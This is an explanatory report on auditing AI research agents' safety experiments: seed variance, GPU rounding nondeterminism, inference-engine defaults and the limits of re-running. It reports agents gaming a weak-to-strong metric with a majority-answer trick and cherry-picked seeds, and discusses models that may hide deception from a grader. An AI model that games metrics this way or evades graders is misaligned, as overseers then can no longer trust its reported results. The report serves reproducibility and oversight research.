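# Re-running AI agents' safety experiments: nondeterminism, seed variance and the limits of checking

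## What re-running an agent's experiment means

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little human help. AI developers now use such agents in safety research to find out whether a model deceives its users or helps with dangerous requests, and to test ways of training it not to. The agents produce results faster than people can check them, so an auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, has to decide which ones to believe. The obvious check is to run the experiment again and see whether it gives the same number. This check is useful but weaker than it looks, because machine-learning experiments often give slightly different numbers each time they are run, even when nobody has made a mistake, and because "run it again" can mean several different things.

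Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the kind of result an auditor would want to check. Nine agents, all copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels training data and a stronger model learns from those labels, with the goal that the strong model outperforms the weak one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

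The agents were trying to raise a number called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Write w for the weak teacher's score on test questions kept out of training, c for the score the strong model reaches when it learns from the correct answers, and s for the score it reaches with only the teacher's labels. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the correct answers. With invented scores of w = 60, c = 80 and s = 75, the PGR is 0.75. The denominator here is only 20 points, so a one-point change in s moves the PGR by 0.05.

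*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The best method also worked on two tasks the agents hadn't optimised for, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

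Then the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training infrastructure. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which Wen and colleagues put within the noise floor, meaning that chance alone might produce a gain that size. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently didn't get a production trial.

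That trial used different models, data and training set-up, so it wasn't a re-run of the original experiment. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they drew out the production model's preferences too crudely. The 0.97 could be accurate for two small models but useless for Sonnet 4. An auditor who doubts that figure has to go back to the experiment that produced it.

### Five stages, and chance in each

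From here on, this report uses a simpler example with invented figures. A research agent fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a modest set of examples) to make it less deceptive. It gives the model the same 400 prompts before and after training, and a model grader (a language model that scores another model's outputs) labels each answer deceptive or not. After a single training run, the agent reports that the rate of deceptive answers fell from 30% to 20% (from 120 answers to 80).

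Most safety experiments on language models go through the same five stages: train, generate answers, grade, aggregate, report.

Training depends on a seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of newly added weights and the order in which the model sees its examples. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. The agent's 20% is therefore one draw from a spread of possible results, and the agent can't tell from a single training run how wide that spread is. Results can also differ between executions of the same code with the same data and seed, a variation called nondeterminism.

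A model usually picks each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce an honest answer in one run and a deceptive one in the next. An auditor's control over this variation depends on who runs the model. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) is a benchmark whose test questions can be regenerated exactly from a seed, but it offers only a partial guarantee that models' scores can be reproduced. Fixed settings and seeds largely remove the variation in models with openly available weights, but a company that hosts its own model can change the system that runs it, and users have no control over those changes.

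The grader is a second language model, so it adds a second source of variation. It may label the same borderline answer "deceptive" on one run and "honest" on the next. In the example, the whole reported improvement is a difference of 40 labels, so grading again could change the result substantially if many of the 400 answers are borderline.

Averaging 400 labels involves no randomness, but the agent's choice of how to analyze them is partly random, because a language model makes that choice by generating text. Suppose 12 of the answers after training are garbled. Counting them as honest gives 80 out of 400, or 20%, and dropping them gives 80 out of 388, or 20.6%. Other choices matter more. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts identical data, the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, and on one dataset their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

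The report stage has the same problem, and the agent also chooses which runs and analyses to mention. Reading the report carefully is only a limited check. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Stanford researchers gave agents different personas but the same data and question, and the agents reached divergent, often opposing conclusions. Independent AI reviewers approved the methodology of 86% of the reports, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. The personas were meant to provoke different conclusions, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent goes wrong. The results still show that a report that looks flawless is weak evidence that another analysis would have agreed.

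### Three ways to run it again

In a same-seed re-run, the auditor executes the agent's code unchanged, with the same data and seed. The cleanest outcome is bitwise reproducibility, where the re-run gives exactly the same bits, and so the same weights, answers and 80 labels. A match shows that the program produces the number in the report, which rules out a made-up figure or a copying error. It doesn't rule out luck, because a seed that happened to give 20% will give 20% again. Wen and colleagues found their agents doing something similar on purpose. The agents tried many seeds, kept the model from the best one, and used that model to train the next generation. A same-seed re-run could reproduce such a result exactly.

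To find out how much of a result was luck, the auditor has to keep the code and change the seed. Suppose five re-runs of the example with new seeds give 24%, 27%, 22%, 26% and 25%, an average of 24.8%. Deception still seems to fall, but by about half as much as the agent reported. None of the five matches the report exactly, which is to be expected. The auditor is looking for statistical reproducibility, which means agreement after allowing for the measured noise. The auditor has to set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, before seeing the new numbers.

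Both of these re-runs repeat every bug in the agent's code. If the script accidentally gives the trained model an extra instruction to be honest, the rate will fall under any seed. The remaining option is to rebuild the experiment by writing new code from the agent's description and checking whether the claim still holds. A successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a successful re-run of the old code. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, the description may be incomplete, or the auditor may have made a mistake.

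Rebuilding an experiment is harder than re-running its code. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI articles, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven articles that had shared both code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 that had shared only data, for which they had to write the code themselves (33%). They classed each experiment's outcome as identical, consistent or failed, where "consistent" means that the numbers differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion. The samples are small and the articles date from the 2010s, but *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with AI agents. The strongest of the four agents tested reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% without the weights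 and 12% without the code.

The 86% figure does not show that shared code makes a result trustworthy. Gundersen and colleagues themselves warn that "repeatability is not reproducibility". The shared code may not implement the method described in the article, in which case running it faithfully reproduces the wrong experiment. Sharing code mostly makes it easy to check whether the same code gives the same result again.

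The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, has three terms for re-running an experiment. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) summarizes them as repeatability when the same team uses the same set-up, reproducibility when a different team uses the same set-up, and replicability when both the team and the set-up differ. These terms fit research agents badly. They depend on who does the re-run, and it isn't obvious that a second copy of the same language model counts as a different team. They also don't distinguish re-running with the same seed from re-running with a new one, which is the difference that matters most to an auditor of a single training run.

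### Re-running the agent

All three kinds of re-run repeat a fixed experiment without involving the agent. An auditor could instead give the agent the original assignment in a new session and have it redo all the research. The agent might then choose a different training method, prompts or analysis, and so run a different experiment.

An agent can reach a different verdict when it analyses the same data again. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated stock-market returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. Each agent analysed 40 of the datasets three times. For the three commercial agents, the chance that two sessions on identical data reached different verdicts was 12%, 15% and 20%. A smaller open-weight model was far less consistent, with all three sessions agreeing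 on only 15% of the datasets that contained a real signal.

The variation between runs differs considerably from task to task. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, reports that the agent Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs of one task, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two runs scoring 100 and one scoring 0 would give exactly those figures. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents training a language model explored different ideas but still finished at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The difference is plausibly due to feedback, since an agent that sees a score after every experiment can correct a bad start, while one that has to draw a conclusion at the end can't.

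Results that are consistent across sessions can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the commercial agents in Liu's study, reported that it could beat the average in 44% of the datasets that contained no signal, so two of its sessions could easily make the same mistake.

Repeating sessions can therefore show how far to trust an agent in general, but it is an unsuitable and expensive way to check one reported number. A second weak-to-strong session would cost about $18,000, like the first, while a single fine-tuning run in that study took under two hours. Researchers who publish agents' work tend to design checks that don't require repeating the session. Liu's replication package contains the complete transcripts, and its scripts regenerate the tables from stored results without calling the agents again. The agent system in Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026) mostly searches for mathematical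 objects and designs that a program can verify, so the checker needs only the finished object.

### What no re-run can establish

Suppose every re-run of the example succeeds: the same seed gives 20%, and new seeds and an independent rebuild give close to 20%. The auditor then knows that this training reliably lowers the number of answers that this grader labels deceptive on these 400 prompts. The re-runs don't show whether the model has become more honest. It may have learned to phrase its deceptions in a way the grader doesn't detect, and every re-run would then reproduce the same lower score.

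The weak-to-strong agents did something similar. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore its teacher. The experiment was meant to test learning from a weak teacher, so a high PGR obtained this way is not evidence about supervision. Anthropic detected such entries and disqualified them. But Wen and colleagues note that on mathematics and coding these tricks also worked on test questions of a different kind from the training data, so neither a re-run nor a standard test of generalisation would have exposed them. Ganesan reports a more basic error in one fully autonomous run, where an agent wrote a score with its direction reversed. None of the system's checks caught it, including an adversarial audit and a blind re-check of the result.

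In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute turn this worry into a general argument. They assume, generously, that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. On their account, the final product of automated safety research is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Nobody can measure that directly without putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they reveal. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and an agent that learns from human approval will make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.

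Several results that support the same claim provide weaker evidence together if they share a source of error. Suppose ten results each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' work to be closer to the second case, because copies of a model share weights and training data and so tend to share blind spots. Re-running all ten experiments doesn't reduce the risk from a shared assumption, because each re-run makes the same assumption as the original.

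I find no step here that looks obviously wrong, but the argument is a forecast and comes without an error rate.

 

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch. Their strongest argument is that in most sciences a wrong result eventually conflicts with later work, whereas an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

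In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to train such failures out of models. They point out that researchers already have public benchmarks for deception, flattery of the user and similar faults. For these faults, people can choose the benchmark before the agent starts and use it to judge whether a fix works, without relying on the agent's write-up. In the running example, this means choosing the 400 prompts and the grader in advance and keeping both out of the agent's control. The agent then has much less freedom to choose what counts as success, and the auditor has a definite test to re-run.

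The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Somebody still has to judge whether the benchmark measures deception, and that judgement can be wrong even if the benchmark is set early. Separate benchmarks for ten faults also don't add up to an assessment of the whole system. Chen and colleagues accept both limits. They call their evaluations proxies for how a deployed model might misbehave, and they don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

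## Why the same computation gives different numbers on a GPU

A same-seed re-run repeats the same operations on the same numbers, so it ought to give the same bits. It often doesn't, even on the same machine. Computers round the numbers they add, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the order of the additions. Horace He demonstrates this with two sums in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025):

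(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In exact arithmetic both sums equal 0.1, but a computer stores a number in floating point, as a fixed count of significant digits plus an exponent. The usual format holds about 16 digits. Writing 1e20 plus 0.1 in full needs 22, so the 0.1 is lost in the first sum. In the second sum the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

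Language models usually run in much coarser formats, which save memory and time. A common one, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits, so the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the small numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

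### From a rounding error to a different grade

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and each logit results from a long chain of sums. A GPU, the processor that runs most models, divides these sums among many small cores and then adds up the parts. If a re-run divides the sums differently, the logits change slightly.

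Usually this has no effect. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. If the agent sets it to zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so a tiny change matters only when the top two logits are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over the same texts one at a time and then 32 at a time, and the token with the highest logit changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and none in FP32.

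Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". From that word on, the two runs continued different texts, so their answers could diverge further.

Longer answers have more chances to contain a flipped token. If each token had a 0.2% chance of flipping, roughly the rate in the small model, a 100-token answer would have an 18% chance of containing at least one flip, and a 1,000-token answer would have an 86% chance. These figures assume that flips are independent, which is only roughly true because they cluster at near-ties.

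A different text sometimes leads to a different answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy the server was, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. In the running example, the grader would then receive a different answer and might label it differently. Rounding inside the grader can also change the label even when the answer stays the same.

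Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent these differences. As *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, points out, temperature affects only how the model picks a token from the logits, which rounding has already changed. Fixing the sampling seed has the same limitation. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that two set-ups with the same sampling seed chose the same token over 98% of the time when both were continuing the same text. A single different token is enough for the two outputs to start diverging.

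### Random timing or batch size

Thinking Machines Lab argues that random timing, the common explanation for why a GPU divides the same sum differently, misses the main cause. The explanation is that GPU cores work in parallel, and if each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an operation called an atomic add), the order of the additions depends on which core happens to finish first. Yuan and colleagues give roughly this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their wording.

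Horace He's first piece of evidence is a test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets the same bits every time, even though its cores work in parallel. He adds that the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. A server given exactly the same set of requests therefore returns exactly the same outputs.

A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the set of requests in the batch changes from run to run. The server's kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) divide up the work according to the size of the batch. With 500 sums and 100 cores, each core can do whole sums. With a single long sum, that would leave 99 cores idle, so the kernel splits the sum into pieces and combines the results. The same request can therefore go through a different order of additions when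 the server is quiet than when it is busy. This looks random to the user, who can't see the other requests.

According to He, most systems lack batch invariance, the property that an input's output doesn't depend on which other inputs the system processes with it. To test this, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

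This was one prompt on one model, but other tests support the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests on a smaller model with several mixtures of prompts. In 50 trials each, the normal mode gave between 1 and 18 different outputs, and the batch-invariant mode always gave one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice as a control and never saw a token change. Even the measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit He's explanation, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware rather than repeated runs of the same set-up.

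The random-timing account is partly right about generation, though. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. vLLM is a widely used open-source library for running models. Its documentation page *Batch Invariance* says that the library's batch-invariant mode adds up part of the adapter's computation in a fixed order "instead of with atomics", which implies that the normal mode uses atomic adds there. An auditor who re-runs a model that an agent fine-tuned this way may therefore see differences even with an identical batch.

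Batch-invariant kernels also don't help if the software chooses between them according to the batch. Xin and colleagues show that software does choose this way, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. They also found that results can differ because a model groups its sums differently when it processes 150 tokens at once than when it processes 100 and then generates 50.

A quick test can miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with 512-token texts, their model gave the same logit gaps at every batch size they tried. With 384-token texts, more than half the gaps changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none changed at 32. An auditor who tested only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant.

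### How far whole scores move

An auditor usually compares scores, which average over many answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

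| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is surprisingly large. It is about the same as the 9.1 points expected if a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was right. Twelve set-ups give only a rough estimate, and each answer on a test this short is worth 3.3 points. Even so, a five-point improvement on such a test from one run at temperature zero is weak evidence of a real improvement.

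The same model's score on MATH500 was far steadier, although over 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text. Different steps often lead to the same final answer, and changes from right to wrong largely cancel changes from wrong to right in an average over 500 problems.

Long reasoning makes the effect larger. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of a reasoning model's answer length across set-ups was about 9,000 tokens, compared with 119 and 211 tokens for the two non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write longer answers, which leaves more room for near-ties between the two most probable next tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties occur often in these models.

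In a large test with one-token answers, by contrast, a flip has no later text to change. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Across batch sizes from 1 to 128, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.61% of the average accuracy. At an accuracy of 70%, that would be about 0.4 percentage points. Shuffling the answer options had a slightly larger effect, at 0.75%.

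Agents are likely to be among the worst affected, because an early change can alter which commands an agent runs and everything it reads afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' benchmark scores still varied between runs at temperature zero. For one model, the variation was higher at temperature zero (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%). The study attributes the variation at temperature zero to the software and hardware that run the model, though some may come from the agents' tools.

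Averaging over several answers to each problem also reduces the effect. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling, the first DeepSeek model's AIME'24 score in BF16 had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. The standard deviation with 64 answers was higher in FP32, at 0.7 points, so ordinary sampling noise probably matters more than rounding with that many answers.

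In the running example, the agent reported 80 deceptive answers out of 400 after training. If the labels changed at the rate that Xin and colleagues found for mathematics answers, about ten would change. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically move by about three, or 0.8 points. Rounding while generating answers could explain why a re-run gives 19% or 21%, but it couldn't plausibly explain the whole fall from 30% to 20%. It might explain a fall that large if the experiment used only 30 prompts and the model generated thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

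### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even when this leaves some cores idle. For attention, the operation in which a model uses earlier text, Horace He fixes the size of each piece of a sum, so a sum over 1,000 entries is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The number of pieces usually depends on the GPU's workload, so the same 1,000 entries might be split into four pieces of 250 at one moment and summed as a single piece at another.

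In He's test, a batch of 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS, which built on this work for the library SGLang, measured an average slowdown of 34%. The slowdown appears larger in later measurements on larger models. Xin and colleagues found that, with models running across four GPUs, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's mode more than doubled the running time.

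Both papers propose methods with lower overhead, so their comparisons may be biased against the existing modes. *Detent* keeps the fast kernels but prevents the batch from affecting which one is used, with an overhead of 4% to 17% by the paper's own measurements. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch fixed, with an overhead of 5% to 7%.

Running the model in FP32 also removes most of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues found that 2.2% of one model's MATH500 answers still differed between set-ups. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as stable.

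Library support for batch invariance has grown but is unfinished, and vLLM's documentation still labels it a beta feature. An earlier version of the documentation listed an NVIDIA H100 or newer chip as a requirement, but the current one also covers older NVIDIA GPUs and hardware from AMD and Intel. It also lists the models vLLM's developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-OSS. Batch invariance only keeps results from changing with the batch, so a different GPU or software version can still change the bits.

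These slowdowns matter a lot to a company with millions of users. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could force a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%, and suggests that slowdowns like this have largely confined deterministic inference to debugging and verification. They matter much less to an auditor, who is doing verification and may only need to run 400 prompts, even if each takes twice as long. Access is the harder problem, because only the company hosting a model can turn on a deterministic mode.

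### Training

Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient, a measure of how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The random-timing explanation is correct for this pass. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how many cores contribute to the same entries of the gradient in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention. By default, each core adds its part with an atomic add when it finishes, so the order of addition can change between runs. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that nondeterministic kernels of this kind gave bit-identical results across runs for at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

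Training on several GPUs requires another sum, because each GPU computes a gradient from its own share of the examples and the software then adds the gradients together. Two gradients give the same total in either order, even after rounding, but the total of three or more can depend on how they are grouped. The software can pass a running total around a ring of GPUs or add up partial totals in a tree, and the two methods can round differently.

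Small errors persist more easily in training than in generation. During generation, a slightly different logit usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so the text stays the same. But in training, a slight change in a gradient usually changes some of the weights, and every later gradient depends on those weights.

Both problems affect reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, because a flipped token also changes the training data. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two round differently. Xin and colleagues found that when a trainer recomputed the probabilities of the generated tokens, only 1% to 48% matched bit for bit. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly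 when the two programs agreed exactly or when a standard correction was applied. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse, which their method prevented. These comparisons appear to use one run per setting, so they show that rounding can decide whether a training run succeeds, but not how often it does.

Settings that make training deterministic already exist. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, has a setting that permits only deterministic versions of its operations. For reinforcement learning, LMSYS combined this setting with an older version of FlashAttention, the deterministic mode of the training framework Megatron, a fixed workspace for matrix multiplication and the ring method for combining results across GPUs. Two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model then produced identical curves.

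Most of the slowdown from determinism comes from attention, where cores have to wait for one another before adding their results. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 slows attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. They made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast by rearranging the work so that cores spend less time waiting, and they say that making the other operations deterministic usually slows them little. *FoldAttention* reports that, in tests of its own method, a whole training step ran within 0.5% of the speed of nondeterministic kernels, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. Even a slowdown of a third would add less than an hour to a fine-tuning run of under two hours, like those in the weak-to-strong study.

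The research agent has to turn these settings on before the original run, because an atomic add leaves no record of the order in which the cores finished, and an auditor can't reconstruct it afterwards. If the agent trained with the default settings, a re-run with the same seed may well end with different weights, and the mismatch isn't evidence that the agent misreported anything.

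## Changes in libraries, drivers and hardware between runs

Deterministic settings can make an experiment produce bit-identical results when it is run twice on the same machine with the same software. An auditor who repeats the experiment six months later rarely has that machine or that software. The agent's code may be identical, but it calls libraries that have since changed, and those libraries run on a newer driver and perhaps a different GPU. If a company hosts the model, the company may have changed the model too.

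Some of these changes add noise, which raises the score on some runs and lowers it on others. Others add a shift, which moves the score by the same amount every time. Suppose the auditor's set-up shifts the score by b points, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of σ points to each run. The average of n re-runs then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

More re-runs shrink only the second term. With b = 4 and σ = 2, the typical error is 4.5 points after one re-run and still 4.0 after sixteen. The average of sixteen re-runs would also look precise, so the auditor might confidently reject a number that was correct on the original set-up.

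### Defaults and chat templates

The largest measured shifts come from settings that don't appear in the experiment's code. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. They ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and on the reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the models, prompts, GPU and 16-bit precision the same, set the temperature to zero, and ran one prompt at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with transformers and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Each score was identical across all twelve seeds, so repeating either run would not have revealed the 16.6-point gap.

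Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two Ollama defaults. One is a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, although mathematical working often has to repeat them. Switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The other is an extra start-of-text marker in front of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. The researchers tested each fix separately, so the gains don't simply add up. Another model, Qwen3 4B, scored the same with and without the penalty, and its prompt format doesn't use the marker. An auditor therefore can't measure the shift on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

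*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults of five tools for running models. If the code doesn't limit answer length, vLLM stops after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. For a small Llama model, the default temperature is 0.6 in transformers, 0.8 in Ollama and 1.0 in vLLM. In the running example, an answer that stops after 16 tokens has little room for a deception, so a change in the default length limit could lower the deception rate without any training.

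A chat template marks which parts of a prompt are instructions and which come from the user. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Changing either one changes the model's input, which usually shifts its output. Masoudian and colleagues ran the same weights on the same engine both directly and through LangChain, a library that adds its own prompt handling. At temperature zero, the small Llama model's scores differed by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures, while two other models' scores differed by less than one point. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the template consistently lowered the accuracy of models trained to follow instructions.

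A difference in default settings between tools can look like a rounding effect. At temperature zero, Masoudian and colleagues found that vLLM matched transformers almost exactly on two models but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for the third, a small Qwen model. They attribute this to rounding in vLLM's kernels, but a different default may be a simpler explanation. According to their list of defaults, transformers applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 to this Qwen model and vLLM applies none, and they don't mention setting the penalty for the temperature-zero runs. The two tools have the same default for the models that matched. If this is the cause, one line in the script would have removed most of the difference. They also estimate that the choice of tool explains about 39% of the variance that users see under default settings, and that figure may be too high for the same reason.

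The choice of engine also affects safety scores. Pape and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model with prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training, and the attacks' success rate differed by up to 8.9 points between engines. That difference is nearly as large as the ten-point fall that the agent in the running example reported.

Neither study compared versions of the same engine, though auditors encounter a new version more often than a different engine. Defaults can also change between versions, and Masoudian and colleagues cite work by Biderman and colleagues (2024) in which updates to a popular evaluation library shifted the scores of unchanged models.

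### Kernels, compilers, drivers and chips

Most changes below the engine affect only rounding. A library chooses kernels based on the GPU, and a compiler may merge operations or run them at a different precision. The driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU, also compiles some code for the chip when a program starts. Any of these can change the rounding enough to change which token the model picks.

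At temperature zero on a fixed set-up, a change in software or hardware usually flips the same tokens in every re-run, so it shifts the score in a consistent direction, though that direction is hard to predict. Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching, in which an engine reuses its earlier work on the opening of a prompt. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on 198 science questions rose by 3.5 points (seven questions) on Ollama and fell by 0.5 points (one question) on another engine, llama.cpp. Adding more prompts reduces this kind of error, but repeating the same prompts doesn't.

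Moving to coarser number formats is more likely to lower scores. Masoudian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mekala and colleagues in which models stored in 8-bit or 4-bit formats lost 2 to 8 points of accuracy.

The type of GPU seems to matter much less than the engine. The table gives the DeepSeek model's percentage accuracy on GSM8K when Pape and colleagues ran it on two types of NVIDIA GPU.

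| Engine | H100 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 78.5 |

Changing the GPU moved no score by more than 0.7 points, and Ollama stayed about 16 points below transformers on both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report a larger hardware effect. They ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs, and scores on AIME'24, the test of 30 competition problems, differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Chance probably explains much of this, because similar models' scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the study's tests on AIME'24, the five averages would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware. Chance may also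 explain the difference they found between two evaluation frameworks. One model scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy, a difference of four correct answers over three runs of 30 problems.

None of these studies changed only the driver. Masoudian and colleagues used a single driver version throughout and list this as a limitation. A driver update would plausibly cause a small shift like those from other rounding changes, but that is a guess.

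Changing the GPU has a larger effect on training, where small errors accumulate in the weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and still got different results. The GPUs have different numbers of cores and so divide the sums differently. Models trained on different GPUs can reach similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual predictions. Earlier work that they cite, including a 2021 study by Zhuang and colleagues, had made training repeatable only within a single type of GPU, and made it considerably slower.

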